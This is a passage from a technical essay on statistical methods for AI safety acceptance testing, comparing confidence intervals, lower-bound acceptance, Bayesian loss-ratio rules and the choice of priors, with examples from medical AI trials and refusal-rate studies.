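When the system is 99% safe, the large-sample interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time, nearly always because the test found no failures. The Wilson and flat-prior intervals also contain the true rate less than 95% of the time, but they err in the harmless direction, by placing the safety rate too low. They miss when the system happens to fail three or more times. The argument for these intervals therefore still holds after the change of prior, at least for deciding whether a system is safe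 enough.

### Related prompts and paired comparisons

All of these intervals assume that trials are independent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It ran 1,000 prompts five times each and computed Wilson intervals as if all 5,000 trials were independent. If a jailbreak that works once tends to work again, those intervals are too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, reports both Wilson intervals and intervals that allow for trials sharing a prompt and a game. The second kind were wider by a median factor of 4.1.

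Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests whose questions come in groups, as in reading comprehension. Miller's standard error, which allows for this grouping, still gave too little coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ had the right coverage at every size. The researchers knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian equivalent.

Anglin has since tested an interval that puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula in place of the number of trials, and reduces that size further if there are few groups. Its coverage in simulations was around 95%. Suppose the 100 prompts are really 20 scenarios in five wordings each, and that differences between scenarios account for a quarter of the variance in the results. The effective sample size is then 100 / (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 50. For a score of 98%, the lower end of the Wilson interval drops from 93.0%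 to 89.5%, before the further reduction for few groups.

Researchers also disagree about which method to use when comparing two models on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had too little coverage in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo prefers an older method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary win for each model before applying a large-sample formula. In tests of up to 100 prompts, the Bonett-Price method had a worst-case coverage of 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it wrongly found a difference between equally good models less often. For the two models compared earlier on 500 prompts, the Bonett-Price method gives an improvement of 2.0 points ± 1.6, almost the same as the ordinary paired formula.

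Arawjo also found that the Bayesian paired method gets worse beyond about 125 prompts, even though more data should help. The likely cause is how the software computes the interval. It draws 10,000 guesses at the two models' rates and their correlation, and weights each guess by how well it fits the results. With more data, fewer guesses fit, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. If so, the fault is in the computation rather than the Bayesian approach, and a better sampling method would fix it. Until then, a team with several hundred prompts should not assume that a method recommended for small tests will suit a test of that size.

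### Is Clopper-Pearson too cautious?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. The disagreement is about whether "95%" should be the average coverage over all possible true rates or the minimum coverage for every true rate. Wilson intervals achieve 95% coverage on average, and Clopper-Pearson intervals exceed it. Of the intervals compared here, only Clopper-Pearson guarantees the 95% minimum.

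Thulin measured how far the coverage of approximate intervals can fall below the nominal level. With 250 trials and true rates between 1% and 99%, the minimum coverage is about 93% for the Wilson interval and about 88% for the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Even with 2,000 trials, neither interval has a minimum above 94%.

In safety testing, the rates that matter are near 100%, so an interval needs good coverage there. Defenders of average coverage accept poor coverage near 0% and 100%, where the worst cases usually lie, because few people need an estimate there. Some regulators already require exact intervals, which need only modestly more trials. To get an interval five points wide when the true rate is 95%, a team needs about 330 trials with the exact Clopper-Pearson method and about 290 with Jeffreys.

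The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson seldom changes an acceptance decision, though. Most of the extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval is at the upper end of the safety rate, which does not affect the decision. With 2 failures in 100, both lower ends are 93.0%, and the two methods allow the same number of failures in every row of the acceptance table.

Using the Jeffreys interval can change whether a system passes. Brown and colleagues recommend it alongside Wilson for small samples, and it did well on average in Arawjo's simulations. But after one failure in 100, its lower bound is about 95.4%, so it would pass a system that Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reject. Under Jeffreys, a system whose true rate is exactly at the threshold would pass 3.7% of the time. A team that wants a firm limit on false acceptance has good reason to choose Clopper-Pearson, especially for one-sided bounds,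 where Thulin notes that the Wilson method performs very poorly.

The guarantee holds only if the failures follow the binomial distribution. Thulin thinks users can often be sure of this. The assumption is reasonable for prompts drawn independently and answered once each, but not for 20 scenarios in five wordings each. In that example, allowing for the related prompts lowered the bound by 3.5 points, whereas switching from Wilson to Clopper-Pearson on the original 100 independent prompts lowers it by less than 0.1 points.

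## Accepting a system only on its lower bound

Under lower-bound acceptance, a system passes only if the lower confidence bound on its safety rate reaches the threshold, however good its observed score is. A system whose interval straddles the threshold therefore fails. Most of the examples below use a one-sided 95% bound, which is slightly more lenient than the two-sided interval in the earlier acceptance examples.

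The main argument for the rule is that missing evidence counts against the system. A system that shows no failures on ten prompts has a perfect score, but its lower bound is only 74%. If acceptance depended on the score alone, the system would pass and the developer would have a reason to stop testing, because further prompts could only lower the score. Requiring the lower bound to meet the threshold gives the developer a reason to keep testing, since a good system's bound tends to rise as the test grows.

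The rule also limits false acceptance before testing starts, without anyone having to guess how safe the system is. With an exact binomial bound, a system below the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. With 100 prompts and a 95% threshold, the rule accepts a system whose true safety rate is 92% about 0.2% of the time, compared with 18% for the rule that uses only the observed share.

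### How many tests a pass requires

The smallest test that a system can pass is one without any failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a system exactly at the failure limit must have at most a 5% chance of such a result:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

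n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 prompts. It needs more prompts for each failure it wants to allow.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Prompts needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper on medical studies that find no adverse events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using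 it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact figure of 9.5%.

The system with 2 unsafe replies in 100 does not qualify, because the one-sided lower bound on its safety rate is 93.8%, below the 95% threshold. The bound is 93.8% because a system with a 6.2% rate of unsafe replies would give two or fewer in 5% of such tests. Two unsafe replies would be acceptable only in a test of at least 124 prompts. With 100 prompts, the system may give at most one unsafe reply, which results in a lower bound of 95.3%.

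Because failures come in whole numbers, the 100-prompt rule is a little stricter than intended. A system exactly at the threshold passes 3.7% of the time instead of 5%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound that removes this extra strictness. The paper is about robots, which researchers often test in fewer than 50 runs. Its method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound, which brings the chance of error to exactly 5%. This is the tightest bound available, but a system with 2 failures in 100 would pass on about 16% of random draws, and a developer would struggle to justify a safety decision that depended on the draw.

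Vincent and colleagues also insist that testers fix the number of runs in advance. If a team keeps testing until the results look good enough, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

### Which value the bound has to beat

Medical regulators have already accepted an autonomous AI system on this kind of evidence. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and no doctor checks its result. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, 819 of whom could be fully analysed. The trial had to show that two rates were high enough: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears.

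| | Observed | One-sided 97.5% lower bound | Value the bound had to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 81.1% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 86.5% | 77.5% |

Both lower bounds exceeded their pre-set values, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device. The paper's abstract instead compares the results with 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which come from the alternative hypotheses the researchers used to plan the size of the trial. The lower bound on specificity exceeds 82.5%, but only the point estimate for sensitivity exceeds 85%, so the device would have failed if the lower bound on sensitivity had needed to reach that value. To pass at the same detection rate, the trial would have needed roughly 900 people with the disease.

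The trial also shows how to count missing evidence against a system. Forty participants had no completed reference grading, so nobody knew whether the device was right about them. In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed it was wrong about all forty. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and the lower end of its interval to 76.7%, still above 75%.

A later eye-screening device, AEYE-DS, had to meet higher thresholds. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trials with more than 1,200 patients. According to Innolitics's summary of the device's FDA filing, the lower bounds in the pivotal study had to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. With one image per eye, they were 83.3% and 88.2%.

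Hospitals that want to certify an AI system on their own records usually have fewer cases. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, simulated this kind of certification for a small language model that diagnoses patients. The system accepts the half of its diagnoses with the best supporting evidence and sends the rest to clinicians. Before using it, a hospital checks it on 120 to 300 past cases, so the accepted group has 60 to 150. The one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses in that group must reach 95%. If it does not, the hospital tries a version that runs each consultation five times, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case.

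The researchers repeated this on 200 random splits of each dataset, certifying on one part and checking on the other. For common acute conditions, the single-run version passed in 98% of splits, and whenever it passed, it also reached 95% in the check. For abdominal pain, it passed in only 17.5% of splits, and most of the remaining splits moved to the five-run version. In 3.5% of splits, the whole procedure passed a system that then fell below 95% in the check.

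In the liver cancer results, a single case could decide whether the model passed. Across all 181 patients, the model was right in 90 of the 91 diagnoses it accepted (98.9%), yet it passed in only 28% of splits. With 60 accepted cases, one error lowers the Wilson bound to 92.9%, which is too low to pass. The model could therefore pass only when its one wrong diagnosis fell outside the 120 cases used for certification, which happens by chance about a third of the time.

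The stricter bound did help when the model was worse. After the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, accuracy among accepted cases fell to 94.5%, just below the target. A looser bound, with about 84% confidence, passed the system in 22.5% of splits, and the system then missed the target in all of them. With the 95% bound, the system passed and then missed the target in 1.5% of splits. Both figures are rough because the check covered only about 30 accepted cases in each split.

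The Wilson bound doesn't strictly guarantee the 5% cap. It passes a group of 52 with no errors, which a system at the threshold would produce 6.9% of the time; the exact binomial calculation requires 59. With 150 accepted cases, the Wilson bound allows three errors and the exact method allows two, so a system at the threshold would pass the Wilson test 5.5% of the time, slightly above the cap.

### Assumptions inside the bound

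These examples compute the bound from observed successes and failures. Other proposals add assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured, so their bounds are only as reliable as those assumptions.

One such quantity is the quality of human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a framework from Scale AI for deciding whether a company can deploy an AI agent. In their case study, 16 agents answer audit questions about patient records. An agent's answer stands if its stated confidence is high enough, and otherwise goes to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each agent's cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. The reliability of agent and reviewers together is

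R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers that stand without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewers get right. An agent qualifies if the lower bound on R is at least 76%.

The agent GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. It would not have qualified even with perfect reviewers, because it sent only 10.9% of cases to review and nearly all of its reliability depended on its own answers.

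The other 15 agents qualified, but only on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. No one reviewed the cases, and the lower bounds were calculated as if the 90% were certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to send every case to review, so its lower bound of 90.0% is just the assumed reviewer accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna sent 41.6% of cases to review and had a lower bound of 76.4%. It would fail if reviewers were right less than 89% of the time.

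Chatrath and colleagues publish the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent still qualifies, and say that anyone who estimates this rate from data should use a lower bound for it too. If a company checked 100 reviewed cases and found 90 correct, the one-sided lower bound on the reviewers' success rate would be about 83.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 would no longer qualify.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify high-risk AI in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must handle. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, because both are judgements about how much risk society will tolerate. Then the developer tests the system, which passes only if an upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. The method needs no access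 to the system's internals, and anyone who repeats the test against the same limit can refute the certificate.

The two-stage structure is sound, but the statistical method proposed for the second stage does not yield a true confidence bound. For an image classifier, the method has these steps:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise.
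2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal curve to these values, transforming them first if they do not look normal.
4. Use the tail of the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's confidence would exceed a set limit.
5. Average the estimates over many images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true mean.

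The margin in the last step covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. It treats each image's failure probability as known, but that probability comes from a fitted curve. If the limit is six standard deviations above the mean, the curve implies a failure rate of about one in a billion, which is far too low for the sample to confirm.

Suppose that one alteration in 10,000 triggers a separate kind of failure. A sample of 1,000 altered copies misses it 90% of the time. The remaining values can then fit a normal curve well and pass a test for normality, and the method could report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. If the team counted failures instead, it would see none in 1,000 and report an upper bound of 0.3% for that image, which is much higher than one in a billion but correct.

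In checks that Levy and Perl cite, the method's estimates were within one percentage point of the truth on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. In a test with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the second estimate is too high by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times the failure limit of one in a billion in their main example.

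That example is an automatic emergency-braking system. Levy and Perl call it a demonstration, but it only lists the steps a developer would follow and reports no measured failure rates. The limit is one failure in a billion operating hours, but the method estimates failures per altered image, and the example does not explain how to convert between the two. Even if the estimated failure rate were zero, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images for 99% confidence. The method also starts from images that the system classifies correctly, so it does not count a pedestrian the system misses in an unaltered image as a failure.

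Random alterations also leave out failures that someone could find by searching. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attacks, and they acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. For language models, values from inputs with typing errors often fail the normality test. One remedy Levy and Perl propose is to test a related kind of variation instead, such as replacing words with synonyms. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, which real users often make.

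### The cost to safe systems

Critics usually complain that lower-bound acceptance rejects too many good systems. With 100 prompts and a 95% threshold, a system passes only if it fails at most one prompt. A system that is truly 98% safe has less than half the permitted failure rate, but it has only a 13% chance of no failures and a 27% chance of exactly one, so the rule rejects it about 60% of the time.

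Defenders reply that the fault lies with the small test. The table uses the exact one-sided 95% bound and the same 95% threshold.

| Prompts | Failures allowed | Chance of accepting a system exactly at 95% | Chance of rejecting a 98% system | Chance of rejecting a 99% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 70% | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 60% | 26% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 37% | 5% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 15% | 0.4% |
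| 400 | 12 | 3.6% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A developer who believes a system is 98% safe needs 234 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. The 59-prompt test is the smallest one a system can pass, but a system that is 98% safe would fail it 70% of the time. The extra prompts cost little in automated tests with a model as grader, but much more when experts have to write the prompts or judge the replies. Stricter limits also require many more prompts. If the failure limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,940 prompts.

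Developers can also aim well above the threshold. The IDx-DR researchers planned for a sensitivity of 85% when 75% was required. Because of this ten-point gap, they needed only 149 people with the disease for at least an 85% chance of success. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's cut-off to reach five points above the target on the first set of cases. This margin required more human review, but across the range of targets they tried, 95% of set-ups qualified on the second set, compared with 46% without the margin.

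### A third verdict and staged release

Much of the complaint is about the word "reject", since two failures in 100 are not evidence that a system is unsafe. A report can make this clear by adding a third verdict. The team passes the system if the lower bound reaches the threshold, fails it if the upper bound is below the threshold, and otherwise reports the result as "inconclusive". Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by describing agents that miss the target as "not qualified" or as having "insufficient evidence".

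With 100 prompts, a 95% threshold and one-sided 95% bounds, a system passes with at most one failure, fails with ten or more, and gets an inconclusive result with two to nine. A 98% safe system almost never fails, but it gets an inconclusive result about 60% of the time, and a 92% safe system gets one 72% of the time. An inconclusive verdict describes the evidence more accurately than a forced pass or fail, but in a test this small it is the most likely result for both systems.

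If a system does not pass, the team can run more prompts, provided that it planned to do so in advance, since repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass. It can also choose a safer option than full deployment. In the procedure of Qiu and colleagues, a model that does not pass can still be used, but clinicians review every case.

Staged release gathers more evidence while the system is in use. The developer gives the system to a small group, monitors the results, and expands access only if the lower bound improves. Because the trials are real conversations, any failures affect real users. If a system that is 98% safe handles 300 monitored conversations, about six will include an unsafe reply. That may be tolerable if the replies are mildly rude, but not if they give dangerous medical advice.

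Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends staged release for agents that modify their own prompts, memory or tools. A change goes to limited deployment, before becoming permanent, only if a lower bound shows a worthwhile improvement and further bounds show that protected abilities have not deteriorated by more than a set amount. Lonkar has tested the statistics only in simulation, not on a real agent. Because limited release follows the lower-bound test and does not replace it, the design gives little support to releasing a system whose test was inconclusive. Lonkar also warns that reverting to an earlier version cannot undo an agent's past actions in the outside world, such as sending a payment.

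Another objection, which these replies don't address, is that a cautious bound can lead to a worse decision. Suppose an AI system would replace a human process known to fail 2% of the time, and the system gets through 100 prompts without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, so a rule that requires this bound to be no higher than the human rate would reject the system. Yet a system no better than the humans would have at most a 13% chance of getting through all 100 prompts without a failure. Rejecting the system therefore keeps a human process that may well be less safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in this way when used in later decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

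## Reporting a probability and weighing the costs

A Bayesian team choosing between the AI system and the human process would estimate the probability that the system is safer, then decide whether that probability is high enough given how bad each possible mistake would be. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 100 prompts without a failure give an 87% probability that the system fails less often than the humans, who fail 2% of the time. The team would then switch to the system unless wrongly switching were more than 6.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping the humans.

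### From a prior to a probability

The prior is a curve over the possible failure rates, and it is higher where the team thinks the true rate p is more likely to be. The usual choice for pass-or-fail results is a Beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The mean of this distribution is α/(α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. When α and β are both 1, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat.

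To update the prior, the team multiplies its height at each p by the probability of the test results at that p. For k failures in n trials, the binomial formula makes this probability proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product is

p^(α + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(β + n − k − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with the failures added to α and the safe replies added to β. When graders use more than two categories, *Don’t Pass@k* updates a Dirichlet distribution in the same way, which extends the Beta to that case.

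After 2 failures in 100 trials, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) becomes the posterior Beta(3, 99). The probability that the failure rate is below 5% is the area under the posterior density to the left of 5%. This equals the chance of three or more failures in 101 trials at a 5% rate, which is 0.886. The team can report an 88.6% probability that the system is at least 95% safe. Almost all of the remaining 11.4% lies between failure rates of 5% and 10%, with only about 0.2% above 10%.

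One argument Arawjo gives for Bayesian methods is that many readers already interpret confidence intervals as if they were Bayesian. However, the evalstats package uses only confidence intervals and leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

### The loss-ratio rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the system has an expected cost of 0.114 × C_FA, because there is an 11.4% chance that it is a mistake. Rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.886 × C_FR. Accepting is the better choice when

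C_FA / C_FR < 0.886 / 0.114 = 7.8

If a needless delay would cost $100,000 and releasing an inadequate system would cost $500,000, the ratio is 5 and the team should accept the system. If the release would instead cost $1 million, the ratio is 10 and the team should reject the system, even though the test results are the same.

Kaur derives the same kind of rule in terms of odds, which keeps the evidence apart from the opinions. Let O₀ be the prior odds that the risk is elevated and not acceptable, and let L be the ratio C_FA / C_FR. The test result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Acceptance is right when the updated odds are at most 1/L:

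O₀ × Λ ≤ 1/L, or Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

A developer can publish Λ, and each reader can supply their own costs and prior odds.

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as costly as a delay and thinks elevated and acceptable risk equally likely. Λ must then be at most 0.01. If elevated risk means a 1% harm rate and acceptable risk means 0.5%, the system must complete 915 prompts without a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, it must complete 9,204. The number of prompts depends on the logarithm of the regulator's prior odds, so it changes much less than the odds do. A regulator who thought elevated risk had a 10% probability would need 478 prompts without a failure, and one who thought it had a 90% probability would need 1,351.

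This calculation allows only two possible harm rates, which can change the answer a good deal. Suppose the system with 2 failures in 100 could only have a failure rate of 5% or 2.5%, equally likely beforehand. Λ would be 0.31, and acceptance would be right only if a false acceptance were less than 3.2 times as bad as a false rejection. With the flat prior, the limit was 7.8. It was higher because the flat prior spreads its unacceptable rates up to 100%, and two failures in 100 rule most of them out. The two-rate version has 5% as its only unacceptable rate, and two failures in 100 are still fairly plausible at that rate.

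Both versions also assign the same loss to every inadequate system, whether it fails 5.1% of the time or 20%. If harm grows with the number of failures, the team should compare expected failure rates instead. In the human-replacement example, a flat prior and 100 prompts without a failure give the system an expected failure rate of 1/102, or about 1%. That is about half the human rate, so if a failure does the same harm whether the system or a human causes it, switching has the lower expected harm, and the team doesn't have to choose a loss ratio.

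### How far the prior moves the verdict

The table shows four priors applied to the same 2 failures in 100. The last two are informative. One suits a team whose similar systems have failed about 2% of the time, and the other a team whose similar systems have failed about 10%.

| Prior | Probability of at least 95% safe, before the test | After the test | Accept if the loss ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|
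| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 5% | 88.6% | 7.8 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 14% | 93.0% | 13 |
| Favourable, Beta(1, 49) | 92% | 98.1% | 52 |
| Sceptical, Beta(4, 36) | 13% | 70% | 2.3 |

If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the system passes under the Jeffreys and favourable priors and fails under the other two. The flat and Jeffreys priors lead to opposite decisions even though both are meant to be neutral.

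The flat prior would be an odd opinion to hold about a modern AI system, since it implies a 5% probability that the system meets the threshold and an expected failure rate of 50%. This has little effect on the result here because the test quickly rules out high failure rates. The sceptical prior gives a higher probability of meeting the threshold before the test, 13%, but a lower one afterwards, because it concentrates on failure rates around 10%, which are harder to rule out. So a team that reports only its prior probability of meeting the threshold leaves out how its prior is spread over the failure rates that miss the threshold, which also affects the result. Bowyer and colleagues found that flat-prior intervals have good coverage, but this does not establish which prior a team should use to decide on a release.

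More testing reduces the difference between the results from the two priors. After 8 failures in 400 tests, the probability that the system is at least 95% safe is 99.8% under the flat prior and 99.3% under the sceptical one. A decision-maker using either prior would then accept the system even at a loss ratio of 100.

### The overlap with lower-bound acceptance

After n trials without a failure, the flat prior becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the true failure rate is above a limit p is

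(1 − p)^(n + 1)

Lower-bound acceptance uses (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit p would produce no failures on n prompts. With a limit of 5%, the lower-bound team needs 59 prompts without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%, and the Bayesian team needs 58 to bring its own figure down to 5%.

The match also holds approximately when there are failures. With 2 failures in 100, the flat-prior probability of an inadequate system is 11.4%, and a system exactly at the limit has an 11.8% chance of two failures or fewer. Lower-bound acceptance at 95% confidence therefore passes almost the same systems as a Bayesian rule with a flat prior and a loss ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05).

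The 11.8% is how often a borderline system would do this well, while the 11.4% is the probability that this system is inadequate, given the prior. But most of the practical dispute is about the prior and the loss ratio. A critic who thinks lower-bound acceptance is too strict can argue that a loss ratio of 19 is too high for mildly rude replies, or that the flat prior ignores what the team already knows. Reaching a 95% probability of meeting the threshold takes 38 clean prompts with the Jeffreys prior and 10 with the favourable prior.

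### Sharing information between tasks

When a team has only 50 prompts for each of 20 types of harm, analysing each type alone gives wide ranges, and merging the types hides any that is much worse than the rest. A multilevel model is a compromise between these two approaches. It assumes the 20 failure rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and in effect uses it as the prior for each type.

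Suppose the estimated common distribution is Beta(1, 49), and one type has 3 failures in 50. The model lowers its failure rate from the observed 6% to (1 + 3)/(50 + 50), or 4%. For a type with no failures in 50, it raises the rate from 0% to 1%. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the average. Full multilevel models also allow for uncertainty about the common distribution, which this example ignores.

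Shrinkage makes estimates more stable on average, but it can reverse a verdict. Taken alone with a flat prior, the type with 3 failures has a 25% probability of being at least 95% safe. With the shared prior, the probability is 74%, because under that prior bad luck explains part of the bad result. The shared prior is reasonable if the team had no reason to expect this type to be worse than the others. If it did, for example because the developer had trained the system to help with closely related tasks, the team should model that type separately.

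The UK AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, software for models of this kind. In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that point estimates are no help near a threshold. If a developer sets 25% correct answers as the level of concern for a dangerous capability, a score of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%. They recommend reporting probabilities instead. They designed HiBayES partly for small tests of AI agents, in which a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

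In the first example in HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% on coding, with a 95% credible interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. A simple average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Which figure is better depends on whether users ask mostly reasoning questions, which these statistics don't measure.

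Luettgau and colleagues also conclude that ordinary standard errors are too narrow, but they compare one standard error with the Bayesian model's 95% interval. The standard error for coding is 1.4 points, so the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 44% to 50%, nearly the same as the Bayesian one. The two methods agree when there are this many questions. They also agreed on the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, where both showed a clear difference on the same two benchmarks.

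They also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which would be risky in safety work. Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails on 1 of 20. With flat priors, the old model's interval is about 1.3% to 3.1% and the new one's is about 1.2% to 24%. Under this rule, the models would count as equivalent, although the new one could be several times worse. Testing the new model less makes this conclusion easier to reach.

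The third example is closer to what HiBayES was designed for. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not. Refusals of harmful requests may follow a similar pattern, with models nearly always refusing some prompts and nearly always answering a few others.

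### Refusal rates, prompt by prompt

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. They then restored the usual randomness, collected 50 replies to each request, and estimated a separate refusal probability for every request, starting from a Jeffreys prior. The most likely number of requests with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and there was at least one request that the model almost never refused.

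Longjohn and colleagues read this as four more unreliable refusals than the single run had shown. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the Jeffreys prior leaves about a 2% probability that a request's true refusal rate is below 95% even if the model refuses it all 50 times. With 96 such requests, the expected number with a true rate above 95% would be about 94. When the researchers counted refusals directly, using at least 100 replies per request, 95 requests had an observed refusal rate above 95%. The single run had therefore still missed at least three requests that the model sometimes answered.

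The choice of prior also had a large effect on the study's estimates. The researchers tried five symmetric priors, from the flat Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts nearly all its weight close to 0% and 100%. With five replies per request, the average error in the estimated number of reliably refused requests, out of 100, differed by about 60 between the best and worst priors. If the model refuses a request five times out of five, the probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is 26% under the flat prior and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). The analysis uses the prior once for each of the 100 requests, so these differences add up. A multilevel model would reduce this problem by using the other requests as evidence that most refusal rates are close to 100%.

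### Choosing a favourable prior

The most common objection to Bayesian reporting is that a developer can choose a prior that makes its system pass, and these results support that objection. For example, switching from the flat prior to Beta(1, 49) cuts the number of clean prompts the system needs from 58 to 10.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can criticize a prior once it is stated. They add that a flat prior is often unreasonable too, because evaluators usually know something about similar models and the difficulty of the test. They recommend mildly informative priors and advise checking what results a prior predicts before using it.

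A reviewer can criticize a Beta prior in specific terms. For example, using Beta(1, 49) instead of the flat prior is equivalent to adding 48 safe replies to the data. The reviewer can ask where those replies came from and, if they came from an earlier version of the system, whether the new version is similar enough for them to count.

More complicated priors are harder to audit, because an important assumption can be in a single line of the model that few readers of a safety report would notice. In the first HiBayES example, one such line specifies how much performance is likely to vary between domains, and it implies typical gaps of a few percentage points. The actual gap between coding and reasoning was 37 points. The example had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior, but with only 20 questions per domain the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together.

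A regulator can limit the developer's freedom by setting the prior, or by requiring the developer to fix one before testing and also report the result under a sceptical alternative. Kaur's reporting template includes the loss ratio, prior odds, evidence threshold and likelihood ratio, so that readers can substitute their own values. These measures help most when the test is large enough for reasonable priors to give similar results. In a test of ten prompts, the result depends mostly on the prior, even if the developer states it openly.

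### Assuming the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed for safety-critical software, removes most of the choice of prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion. The beliefs can draw on evidence beyond testing, such as the soundness of the design and the results of formal verification. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of the method to self-driving cars, for which showing safety through road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

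Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. The system then gets through n trials without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how likely its failure rate is to be below a higher limit p. The worst prior has two parts:

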